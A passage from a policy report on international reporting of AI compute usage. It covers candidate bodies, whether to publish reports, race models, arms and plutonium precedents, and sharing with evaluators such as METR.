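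If one body holds every country's reports, a single break-in or veto could affect them all. This is a good reason to send it only customer codes and totals, while national authorities keep the names and contracts. The body could ask them for more about a particular customer. Having to ask would slow its response to a suspicious total, but a thief would get much less information.

Secrecy laws could also keep reports from reaching an international body. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. European privacy law restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities, though a company's name and chip-hours are mostly not personal data. American officials must also protect what companies file. A treaty can override such laws only if each member changes them, so the negotiators should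 attach model wording for every parliament to pass. A provider that had to choose between breaking the treaty and breaking its host country's law would probably obey the host country, because that government could raid its offices.

Finally, customers could move to countries that don't join. If the United States joins and providers report worldwide usage to their home governments, American providers would still report usage in those countries, but local providers would not have to. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and could not easily join a treaty that includes China. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the main nuclear treaty either, but lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under an agreement that also involves the United States.

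### Two designs for a new body

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes building up to an international agency in five phases: running the first tests of leading models, developing the network of national AI institutes, agreeing on safeguards through AI summits, monitoring whether countries comply, and trying out audits and inspections of data centers. Usage would be reported at the national level. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive detailed reports with customers' names removed.

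Belfield also mentions a way to check such reports without seeing a customer's work. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether each chip is in use. A chip that returns its answer late may be running a job that nobody declared.

The agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems, so it wouldn't need to receive a report on the French company, although its inspectors might see one during an audit. To get countries to join, Belfield suggests a separate treaty under which only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Members would also get help with research and a share of the benefits. This could work well while very few companies make the chips.

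Belfield expects the process to take years or even decades, and acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for huge data centers. That is a serious worry because training has quickly become more efficient and the plan leaves data center inspections to the last phase.

Scher and colleagues propose that the two main rivals, the United States and China, first form an Executive Council, which other states could join later, to oversee a technical body. The council could make new decisions only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. All members would send the technical body a register of their chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

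Before a training run that needed approval could begin, the member state would have to report it, including the code, the data and an estimate of total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body would then share information about declared runs with both governments to help them verify compliance themselves.

For the French company, this would be very different from a confidential filing. Its 20,000 chips would reach the draft's training limit within two days, so it could not legally train one model for the full 90 days. If it planned a permitted run, Malaysia would have to report it, and the US and Chinese governments would learn what the company was planning, though the draft would protect its training data against copying.

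Neither rival has to trust a neutral agency, because each has its own inspectors, its own copy of the information and a veto. This design gives more weight to mutual distrust than Belfield's plan does. But middle-sized countries must give their companies' information to the two states whose companies compete most with theirs. They would probably accept this only if they agreed with the draft's premise that superintelligence threatens everyone's survival, or if they would otherwise lose access to chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

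The two designs also have different purposes. Belfield's agency would help countries regulate AI that they intend to keep developing, while Scher and colleagues want to stop most of that development. A country that wants only early notice of large projects needs far less information than the second design would collect.

### Which existing body could do it

The international bodies that could receive the reports differ in what governments have asked them to do, who belongs to them, and whether they have staff who understand chips and cloud computing.

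| Candidate | Mandate | Membership | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Shared methods for testing and measuring AI | About ten governments, including the US and UK, but not China | Strong, though employed by national institutes |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Discussion and assessment of evidence | All UN members for the dialogue; 40 experts for the panel | Expert advisers, but no inspectors |
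| OECD | Economic policy, including voluntary reports by AI developers and standards for sharing tax data | 38 countries, not including China | Strong on data exchange, less so on chips |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | AI cooperation, development and governance, as China proposed it | 29 countries agreed to found it in July 2026; the US does not appear to be among them | No track record yet |

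The network has the most relevant expertise. Its institutes test leading models, and some have close relationships with the companies that would appear in reports. But it is a forum for cooperation and cannot require anything from a provider. It could design a common form and run a trial among friendly governments. Handling confidential filings might also damage the network, since laboratories that voluntarily let institutes test their models could become more guarded.

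The UN has the opposite strengths. Nearly every country belongs, and it can give smaller states a clearer voice than any other candidate could. Its scientific panel could publish totals that national authorities had already combined. A UN body that received individual reports would need a new mandate and secure systems, and its staff would come from countries that spy on one another. The IAEA has experience of all this, but its statute covers nuclear energy. Adding AI would require its members to agree to a major change and might put its nuclear work at risk.

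An international body can help countries share reports without receiving them itself, as the OECD does with bank data. The OECD built the encrypted system that tax authorities use to send the data to one another, but it does not read the data. China takes part in this exchange although it isn't an OECD member, while the United States relies on its own agreements. A similar system could carry compute reports between national authorities, but one of them would have to add up a customer's usage to get a total.

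China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Countries that would never report to an American-led body might report to it, and it could perhaps give them some insight into Chinese providers. But it could not receive most of the world's compute reports without American companies, and Washington is very unlikely to send their customers' details to an organisation based in China. The organisation could eventually hold one group of countries' reports while the network or the OECD handled another's, and the two sides could then exchange totals for large customers. This would be less ambitious than a single global body, but neither side would have to trust the other's institution.

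Talks between the United States and China have produced little that would support even this exchange. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Kimi K3 accusations have since made matters worse. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) described rising tension between the two countries in July. The November export rule then restricted the kind of foreign rental that Chinese companies would disclose under a shared reporting scheme. A Chinese company has little reason to support honest reporting if it would probably lose its chips as a result.

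President Trump has allowed exports of the older H200 chip to China, as Stanciuc notes, so American policy is not uniformly hostile. But the two governments do not appear to have agreed to exchange figures on compute use.

Guterres's call in November 2026 for a framework with independent oversight gives UN members about a year to negotiate. The call, as reported, does not settle who would provide the oversight or what information they would receive. Creating an agency and persuading both rivals to join it within that time looks unrealistic. Governments could more plausibly agree on a shared code for large customers, a standard way to count chip-hours and a rule that providers report worldwide usage at home. All three would have to be in place before any international body could add up the reports, but partner states could start using these measures without waiting for one.

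## Deciding whether to publish the reports

If an authority published the reports, anyone could read them. A national authority could do this as easily as an international body. Anyone could learn from the full record of the 20,000-chip rental that a particular French company had rented the chips in Malaysia from 16 May to 13 August, how much computing they could do, and what the company said it wanted them for. An authority could also publish much less, such as one figure a year for a whole region.

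### What publication would achieve

Publishing the reports would let outsiders check what companies say about themselves. If a developer promised to keep its training below an agreed limit, researchers and journalists could compare the promise with the reports from its compute providers. They could also check whether the authority was doing its job. For example, a published yearly count of filings would have shown how few American banks obeyed their reporting rules in the 1970s and early 1980s, without naming any customers.

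More readers would also catch more mistakes. A customer knows how many chips it rented and can check the report without publication if the provider sends it a copy. A former employee or a competing provider might also know enough to recognise an impossible figure, but they would need the report to be published to see it.

Governments without large intelligence services would probably gain the most from publication. The United States and China will try to estimate each other's computing whatever the rules are, but most UN members can't make such estimates. Publication would let Uruguay read the same reports as the United States on the same day, without anyone's permission.

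Publication could also calm groundless fears. If a rumour spread that a rival country had a cluster ten times larger than any known one, reliable figures might end it. But readers would have to believe the reports were complete, and a government hiding a cluster would presumably leave it out.

### The Institute for Progress on disclosure

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argued for public disclosure in a 2026 report on automating AI research, which means using AI to choose, run and interpret the experiments that lead to better AI. IFP wants leading developers to publish, among other things, how well their internal models do research, how often humans review that work, and how they manage the risks. Each developer would also publish something like a usage report, showing how it divides its compute among initial training, reinforcement learning, other research and commercial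 inference.

IFP thinks the commercial and geopolitical objections are manageable. Leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the general technical facts already, so publishing them would do little to change who is ahead. Details about one company's automation are more sensitive, but IFP would still publish them because it thinks the government and the public need them to respond to a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

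IFP makes exceptions for some particularly sensitive information, which might go only to the US government, and for breakthroughs, which companies might keep to themselves, especially if foreign companies don't know about them. It also opposes a legal duty to publish most of this material. It would limit legal mandates to risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

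None of this covers customer records. Unlike a developer that publishes a breakdown of its own compute, a cloud company that files a usage report reveals its customers' business. IFP's public-interest argument might extend to the few customers that are automating AI research, but it is hard to see how it would extend to a drug company that rents 1,300 chips for three months and crosses 10²⁵ FLOP.

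### What publication would cost

Competitors could use the reports to estimate the cost, size and timing of a company's next model. A public list of large customers and their contract end dates would also help cloud companies win customers from each other. For example, a rival provider could approach the French company in July with a better offer. The French company might be glad of this, but its current provider would have a strong reason to oppose the scheme.

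Customers outside the AI industry would also lose privacy. If published reports showed that a drug company or a bank had suddenly rented thousands of chips, investors and competitors could guess that it had started a major project. The reasons for reporting apply less to these customers than to AI developers, but a low reporting threshold would include many of them.

Publishing the reports would show thieves where to look for model weights. A report that a company has just finished 90 days of training in Malaysia suggests that the weights of a new model may be stored in a data center there. Spies could also try to steal unpublished reports from the recipient, but they wouldn't need to if the reports were public.

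Finally, rivals might respond to the figures by working faster and taking less care. How likely this is depends partly on what they already know.

### How much outsiders already know

Epoch AI uses open sources to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. For Nvidia's chips, it starts with the company's statements to investors that about half of its data center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers. It divides that revenue among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using financial analysts' estimates. It then compares the results with what the companies report spending on buildings and equipment.

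For 2025, Epoch AI's main estimates give Microsoft 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue and Meta about 13 percent. A separate calculation based on the companies' spending gives 18 and 11 percent, so the main estimates are about a sixth higher. The true error could be larger, because the two methods share some of their information. Other sources disagree by more. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, that year. The research firm Omdia later put Meta's purchases at 224,000, and Meta never confirmed whether it had met its target.

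The estimates also have gaps. Epoch AI has only one analyst's figure for Oracle's purchases in 2024, doesn't model the number of chips smuggled into mainland China, and has no full breakdown of the smaller owners.

These methods could not detect the rental in the example. Estimates of Microsoft's share differ by 3 percent, which is 81,000 of the roughly 2.7 million Hopper chips Nvidia sold in 2024. The rental involves only a quarter of that number. Nobody could work out its start and end dates from a company's annual accounts, either.

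Secrecy therefore does little to hide the approximate size of the largest companies' fleets, and publishing rounded yearly totals for them would do little harm. Secrecy gives much more protection to a customer that outsiders have never noticed. Unfortunately, the public would also learn the most from published reports about such customers.

### Two models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a mathematical model to study how information affects a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

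score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care which team succeeds when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

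Armstrong and colleagues calculate the equilibrium for n teams in three states of knowledge. At equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. In each case, safety is capped at 1 if the formula gives a higher number.

- **No information:** no team knows any capability, including its own. Every team chooses a safety level of µ/(en).
- **Private information:** each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.
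- **Public information:** every team knows every capability. The leader chooses ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead over the second team.

The result for the public case follows from comparing the second team's two options. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − ∆ to overtake, which makes winning worth about s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is above ∆/e.

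In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1, µ is 2, and their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6. The stronger team wins 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20 percent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sees that it leads by only 0.4 and cuts its safety level to 0.4, which raises the risk to 60 percent.

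If the weaker team's capability is 0.4 instead, the risk is still 20 percent with private information but falls to zero with public information. The lead is now 1.2, so the weaker team couldn't catch up even by abandoning safety.

The formulas also give the average risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
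| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Publication raises the risk in the first race and lowers it in the second. It makes almost no difference in the third, because five hostile teams take large risks either way.

Ignorance is safest in every row, but companies would still know their own abilities under any reporting rule. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to ignorance because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Leading developers now measure their progress closely, so the useful comparison is between private and public information.

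Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Two states compete, and the one with the higher score usually wins, but not always:

probability that state 1 wins = exp(m × score₁) / (exp(m × score₁) + exp(m × score₂))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.25 wins 56 percent of the time if m is 1, 82 percent if m is 6, and 92 percent if m is 10.

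Public information may lead states to compete less if it shows they are far apart, or to cut corners to win if it shows they are close. When m is low, cutting corners raises the chance of winning only slightly, so even close rivals remain fairly careful. Public information is then safer than private information because it stops weak states from taking risks when they have no real chance of winning. When m and enmity are both high, close rivals cut safety drastically, and public information becomes the more dangerous of the two. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, this switch happens at about m = 6.

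Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early in a technology's development, when researchers are unsure what will work, and to rise towards the end. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. If automation lets a small lead grow quickly, m could be high, which is a reason not to publish exact, current figures on the leading developers.

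The models leave out much of what a reporting scheme is for:

- **Agreements:** the teams can't agree to slow down on condition that the others do the same. Reports could make such a deal possible, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust.
- **Outside pressure:** no regulator or voter reads the figures and demands more safety.
- **Changes in effort:** a team can't respond to bad news by buying more chips or leaving the race.
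- **Bluffing and spying:** the teams don't choose what to reveal, and they can't lie.

The models also assume that teams learn each other's capability, but a usage report shows only how much compute they used. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, yet Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the best American AI models on benchmarks in July 2026. Published totals could therefore make the gap between the two countries' AI models look much larger than it is. Officials might then relax or speed up because they misjudged the gap.

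### The missile gap

The Cold War "missile gap" shows how ignorance can feed an arms build-up. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the Americans learned in 1961 that their estimates were wrong, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet figures might have prevented a dangerous race.

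This may be too optimistic. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had learned the truth. Khrushchev's boast was also public, and a government could bluff in the same way if an authority published its compute figures without checking them.

The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, supports the opposite lesson, because it revealed that the Soviet Union was further ahead than the United States had thought. President Eisenhower made the American satellite programme a higher priority, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, and such examples are much weaker evidence than a test on all the technology races they could find.

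In both models, figures showing that rivals are far apart tend to calm a race, and figures showing that they are close tend to intensify it. The American response to Sputnik fits the prediction about close rivals. The missile build-up after 1961 doesn't fit the prediction about distant ones, because the United States kept building after it learned that it was far ahead. An authority has to decide whether to promise to publish exact figures before it knows what they will show, and it can't count on figures showing a wide gap to slow anyone down.

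### Arms and plutonium

Governments have published sensitive figures about themselves before. Since the early 1990s, the UN Register of Conventional Arms has invited member states to report their yearly imports and exports of weapons such as tanks, combat aircraft and missiles, and anyone can read the public entries.

Participation in the UN Register of Conventional Arms has fallen steeply. According to *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), more than 120 countries were reporting twenty years earlier, but only 40 had reported their 2021 transfers by the end of August 2022. The United States has since withdrawn, according to *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms*, an article by the National Association for Gun Rights, a lobby group that opposed the register.

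The fall in reporting is less serious than it looks. The Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* links it to a lack of "nil returns", in which countries say that they have no major weapons transfers to report. Most countries would file nil returns in a compute scheme too, because they have no very large clusters, and losing those would matter less than losing the American or Chinese reports. But a country that files nothing might be hiding something, so a scheme should make it very easy to report zero.

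The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, goes further and requires its members to report their arms transfers every year. Members can choose to share their reports only with one another, and Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026) describes a consistent trend towards doing so, along with late and missing reports. Control Arms (2026), a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, found that 68 percent of members had filed a report for 2024 by the cut-off date for its analysis. If a compute treaty let each government decide whether to publish, more governments would probably keep their reports private over time. Its members should agree at the start on one level of disclosure that they can tolerate for decades.

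In 1997 Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States agreed to publish each year how much plutonium their civilian nuclear industries held. The IAEA circulates the figures, which the countries generally round to the nearest 100 kilograms. Participation stayed high for two decades, probably because the group was small and every member had an interest in the others' figures.

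However, China does not appear to have published a statement since the one covering the end of 2016. It was expanding its ability to separate plutonium at the time, so other countries lost the figures just as they became more important. The same could easily happen with compute, because a government would have the strongest reason to stop publishing when it was building something it didn't want rivals to see.

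The plutonium figures also show how publication can correct mistakes. Because the figures were public, outside experts were able to point out in 2014 that Japan had left about 640 kilograms of plutonium out of two years' figures. The plutonium was in fuel inside an idle reactor, and Japanese officials replied that they didn't have to count it there.

### The UN's request for environmental figures

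In June 2026 UN Secretary-General Guterres called on every major AI company to measure and disclose a different kind of information, the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems (UNifeed, *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY*, 2026). He also asked companies to commit to powering all their data centers with renewable energy by 2030. The UN's AI Environmental Transparency Initiative aims to make the footprint figures comparable across companies (UN University, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative*, 2026).

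Participation in the UN transparency initiative is voluntary, and the announcement contained no new regulatory requirements, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026). The initiative does not cover FLOP, chip-hours or customers' names. Outsiders could use a company-wide footprint as another way to estimate the size of a company's chip fleet, but they couldn't use it to identify individual customers.

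The environmental figures that companies already publish show why a common form matters. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reported that Google publishes no company-wide figure for water efficiency, because it thinks a global average would hide its approach to local risks. Only Meta discloses the water used to generate its electricity, which typically far exceeds the water that a data center uses itself. Meta could easily look the most wasteful in a comparison of totals because it counts more of its water use. Compute totals would also be hard to compare if one provider reported its chips' peak capacity and another estimated the work its chips did.

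The Antalya AI Pledge, a separate promise, gives some idea of how many companies might volunteer. Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched it at the COP31 climate talks on 16 November 2026 (ITU, 2026). Signatories agree to support cleaner power for AI and better reporting of AI's environmental effects. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* creates no new obligations and leaves data sharing and disclosure subject to national law.

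*COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reported that only nine countries were among the pledge's 90 initial supporters and that Alibaba was the only big technology company to sign. American companies may have had other reasons not to sign, including the pledge's clean energy aims. But if they won't sign a non-binding promise about carbon and water, they are unlikely to voluntarily report their customers' compute use.

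### Totals, bands and delays

An authority can publish useful information without publishing the reports themselves. The simplest option is a total for each country, but the rental in the example involves three countries and could be counted under any of them. A total for customers based in France might cover only one or two companies, so it could nearly identify the customer. A total for chips located in Malaysia would be safer, because customers from many countries rent there.

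Publishing only a world total would be safer still. By 30 June the French company's ceiling would be 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the five leading developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents could do more than a thousand times as much in the same six months. Nobody could find the rental in a world total, but readers would also learn nothing about Malaysia from it.

A country's total can reveal a single customer's usage, depending on which other customers it includes and what the authority has published before. The table shows four possibilities for Malaysia in the first half of the year, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

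| Customers in the Malaysian total | Published total | What a reader could work out |
|---|---|---|
| The French company alone | 7.9 | Anyone who knows that the company is the only customer learns its exact figure |
| The French company and another customer with 5 | 12.9 | The other customer subtracts its own 5 and gets the exact figure |
| The French company, a customer with 5 and three customers with 2 each | 18.9 | The customer with 5 learns only that the French company used at most 13.9 |
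| The same five customers, when the total for the previous half-year was 11 | 18.9 | Anyone who knows that only the French company is new, and assumes that the others' usage hasn't changed, gets the exact figure |

Statistical offices face the same problem when they publish figures about industries with few companies. They commonly withhold a total if it covers too few companies or one company dominates it. Under one test, they withhold a total if the second-largest company could subtract its own figure and estimate the largest company's figure to within, say, 20 percent. The two-customer total fails this test because the estimate would be exact, while the five-customer total passes because the estimate, 13.9, would be 76 percent too high.

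The last row shows why the authority has to compare each total with earlier ones and with its other tables, as well as applying that test. If it withheld Malaysia's total but published totals for Southeast Asia and every other country in the region, a reader could find Malaysia's by subtraction.

Publishing totals in bands prevents most of this arithmetic. Totals of 11 × 10²⁵ and 18.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would both fall in a band from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, so readers couldn't detect the French company's arrival. If the company were the only customer, however, a band from 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would still reveal its usage to within a factor of about three. Bands therefore work best with a minimum number of customers.

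Delaying publication protects the timing of a project. If the authority published each half-year's figures twelve months after the period ended, the rental's first 46 days would appear in a total at the end of the following June, more than ten months after the customer had stopped using the chips. The rest would appear six months later. Both totals would come too late to help a competitor plan its own launch.

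Figures published after a delay would still show how fast computing was growing, but they couldn't calm fears about what a rival is doing now. Last year's gap between rivals is a weaker guide to today's, so the race models suggest that publication would do less both to calm rivals and to push them to speed up. The public would also lose early notice of large projects, although the recipient of the reports would still have it.

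A sensible starting point would combine all these methods. The authority would publish a banded total for Southeast Asia after a one-year delay, if the total covered at least five customers and readers could not easily single out any one of them. It would promptly publish the worldwide number of reports, late filings and penalties, because people need those figures to judge whether the authority is working. The French company would privately receive a copy of its own report so it could correct mistakes. The largest developers could publish rounded yearly figures for their own compute, much as IFP suggests, because outsiders can already roughly estimate them.

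Under this arrangement, the public could follow the growth of AI computing and see whether providers were filing reports. Only someone with access to the French company's named record could check whether it had kept a promise about the size of its training runs.

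## Sharing reports only with cautious actors

An authority could keep the French company's named record to itself, publish it, or show it to a few selected readers. Karnofsky suggested choosing readers of sensitive AI information by how seriously they take the risks of AI.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky imagined several developers getting close to very powerful AI at about the same time, some of them much more careful than others. A careful developer that moved too fast might release a system with dangerous goals, but if it moved too slowly, a careless developer might build very powerful AI first. Karnofsky hoped that careful companies and governments would together be strong enough to stop careless ones from causing a catastrophe. Information could help or hurt that effort, depending on who had it.

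Karnofsky thought careful developers might want to share techniques for making AI safer very widely, since even careless developers might adopt them. He thought they should keep some things secret, such as code that would let a hacker run a dangerous model. A demonstration of how powerful and dangerous a new system is could persuade a careful developer to slow down, but it could also show a careless one what to aim for and make it race harder. He called such information "dual-use", and wanted developers and his imagined agency to decide case by case whether to share it with other careful developers without publishing it.

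Karnofsky used "cautious" to mean more likely to make major efforts to reduce the risk of misaligned AI, which is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. He acknowledged leaving open exactly how to define the term and how to determine who met the definition. To keep the scenario simple, he also assumed that the agency and the leading developer had good intentions and trusted each other. A real scheme couldn't assume good intentions or trust, which is the main reason it would need rules for choosing who sees the reports.

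### What carries over to usage reports

Karnofsky was writing about AI information in general, and a usage report contains much less than he had in mind. Nobody could build a model, or make one safer, just from knowing that a French company rented 20,000 chips in Malaysia for 90 days. Sharing this record with the wrong reader is therefore less dangerous than sharing a model's code. The worry about racing still applies, because a large rental can reveal that a rival is further ahead than anyone thought.

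Careful developers would also gain less from usage reports than from safety research. They can use a new safety technique, but a competitor's compute figures would mainly help them decide how fast to go. A developer might take more time over its safety tests if the figures show that nobody else has a comparable cluster, but it has a reason to hurry if they show a careless rival about to overtake it, because in Karnofsky's account careful developers need to stay ahead. He warned that anyone deciding whether to deploy a risky system is likely to be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

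Governments can do more with a usage report. A regulator that learns of the rental could ask the French company about its safety tests, inspect the data center or, with the right legal powers, order the provider to cut off the customer. Karnofsky was mostly concerned with sharing among AI companies. Selective sharing still makes sense for usage reports, but their most useful readers are public authorities and the experts who work with them.

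### Four hard cases

Calling an actor "cautious" can conflate three qualities: concern about AI risk, the ability to keep secrets, and restraint in using what it learns. A recipient of the reports can have any one of these without the others. Karnofsky's definition covers only concern about AI risk.

Suppose a developer with an excellent safety record asks to read the French company's report. It cares about AI risk, and it probably keeps secrets well because it has to protect its own models. But it competes with the French company, and its managers couldn't forget when the rental ends as they chose when to launch their own next model.

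Conflict-of-interest rules can help when they apply to one person. In the summer of 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired the British government's research agency ARIA, accepted a role at Anthropic. Officials initially agreed that he could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and didn't use ARIA's information to the company's advantage, according to a letter to Parliament from Britain's science minister, McDonald (2026). Clifford resigned in September, days after the role became public, and ARIA had to report to the government every two weeks on how it was applying the safeguards during the handover. Officials can check whether one person left a meeting, but it would be much harder to check whether a competitor's figures had influenced a company's plans.

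A government racing to build powerful AI presents a similar problem, even if it has excellent security. Its officials may sincerely worry about AI risk and believe that the greatest risk is losing the race. Its regulator might pass the report to the ministry that funds the country's own AI projects. Strong secrecy could make this worse, because outsiders would find it harder to discover how the government used the report.

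A small state with weak computer security might have no AI industry to favour and a good reason to read the report, perhaps because the chips are on its territory, but a spy could steal the report from its network. Rather than exclude the state, which would penalise it for being poor, the original recipient could let the state's officials read the report on the recipient's computers without taking a copy.

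An independent evaluator may come closest to having all three qualities. METR, a nonprofit, works with confidential information from several AI developers. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as naming a project in a calendar entry shown on a meeting-room display, or forecasting on a public prediction market about something they may have inside knowledge of.

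METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

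An evaluator also has no legal power to stop a dangerous project, so it can complement a public authority but not replace one.

| Applicant | Care about AI risk | Keeping secrets | Restraint | What it could reasonably read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful competitor | High | Good | Weak, because it gains from the figures | Regional totals and anonymised warnings |
| Racing government | Varies | Very good | Weak and hard to observe | Answers to fixed questions, at the same time as its rivals |
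| Small state with weak security | Varies | Poor | Good | Records about its own territory, on the recipient's computers |
| Independent evaluator | High | Good, with some near-misses | Good if it has no stake in the result | Named records needed for a specific task |

Care is the hardest of the three qualities to test, because anyone can claim it. A scheme could instead base access on how the reader will use the report. A regulator with a legal duty to check large training runs has a use for it, whatever its officials privately believe about AI.

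### What METR could read and the public could not

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, and gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material. Outside evaluators would instead study the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

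The next month METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

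Restricted access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, drew on a private version of the company's August report and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

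A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something did not justify refusing to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

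Byrne's argument seems right but incomplete. Anthropic says it worries about helping other AI developers, and a parliamentary committee doesn't develop AI. But the committee would have to show that it could keep the information secret, and the company would have little protection if it failed to. British MPs can't be sued for what they say in Parliament, though the House can punish them for leaking a committee's papers.

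The dispute also shows the weakness of letting the subject of a report decide who reads it. In a usage reporting scheme, the French company should be able to object to a reader, but someone else should make the final decision. The public should also know what kinds of information the authority is withholding, as it does in METR's case.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more generally to relying on selected readers. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans will lose control of AI, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra therefore thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgments. The objection is weaker for usage reports, because an auditor can check chip-hours against invoices. It applies more strongly to what a reader concludes from a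 report, such as whether the French company's project is dangerous. A scheme could partly meet the objection by publishing its readers' methods and anonymised examples of their decisions.

### How tax authorities restrict their readers

International tax reporting is the best-developed precedent for giving commercially sensitive reports only to approved readers. A large multinational group files a report with its home tax authority showing its revenue, profit, tax and number of employees in each country. That authority forwards the report only to tax authorities that have an exchange agreement and meet certain conditions.

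The receiving authority must keep the reports confidential and use them only for appropriate purposes, such as deciding which companies to examine more closely and studying the economy. It may not use a formula to calculate a company's tax bill directly from the report. If it does, it must give up the resulting tax claim when the company's case comes before the two countries' authorities. This penalty is well designed because it removes the benefit of misusing the report.

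The OECD coordinates yearly reviews of each country's laws on country-by-country tax reporting, how it exchanges the reports, and how it uses them and keeps them confidential. The latest review, *Country-by-Country Reporting* (OECD, 2026), covered 142 countries and territories. The previous review found that more than 120 had domestic reporting rules, up from 115 a year earlier, according to IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025*. The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025) reports more than 4,900 bilateral exchange relationships.

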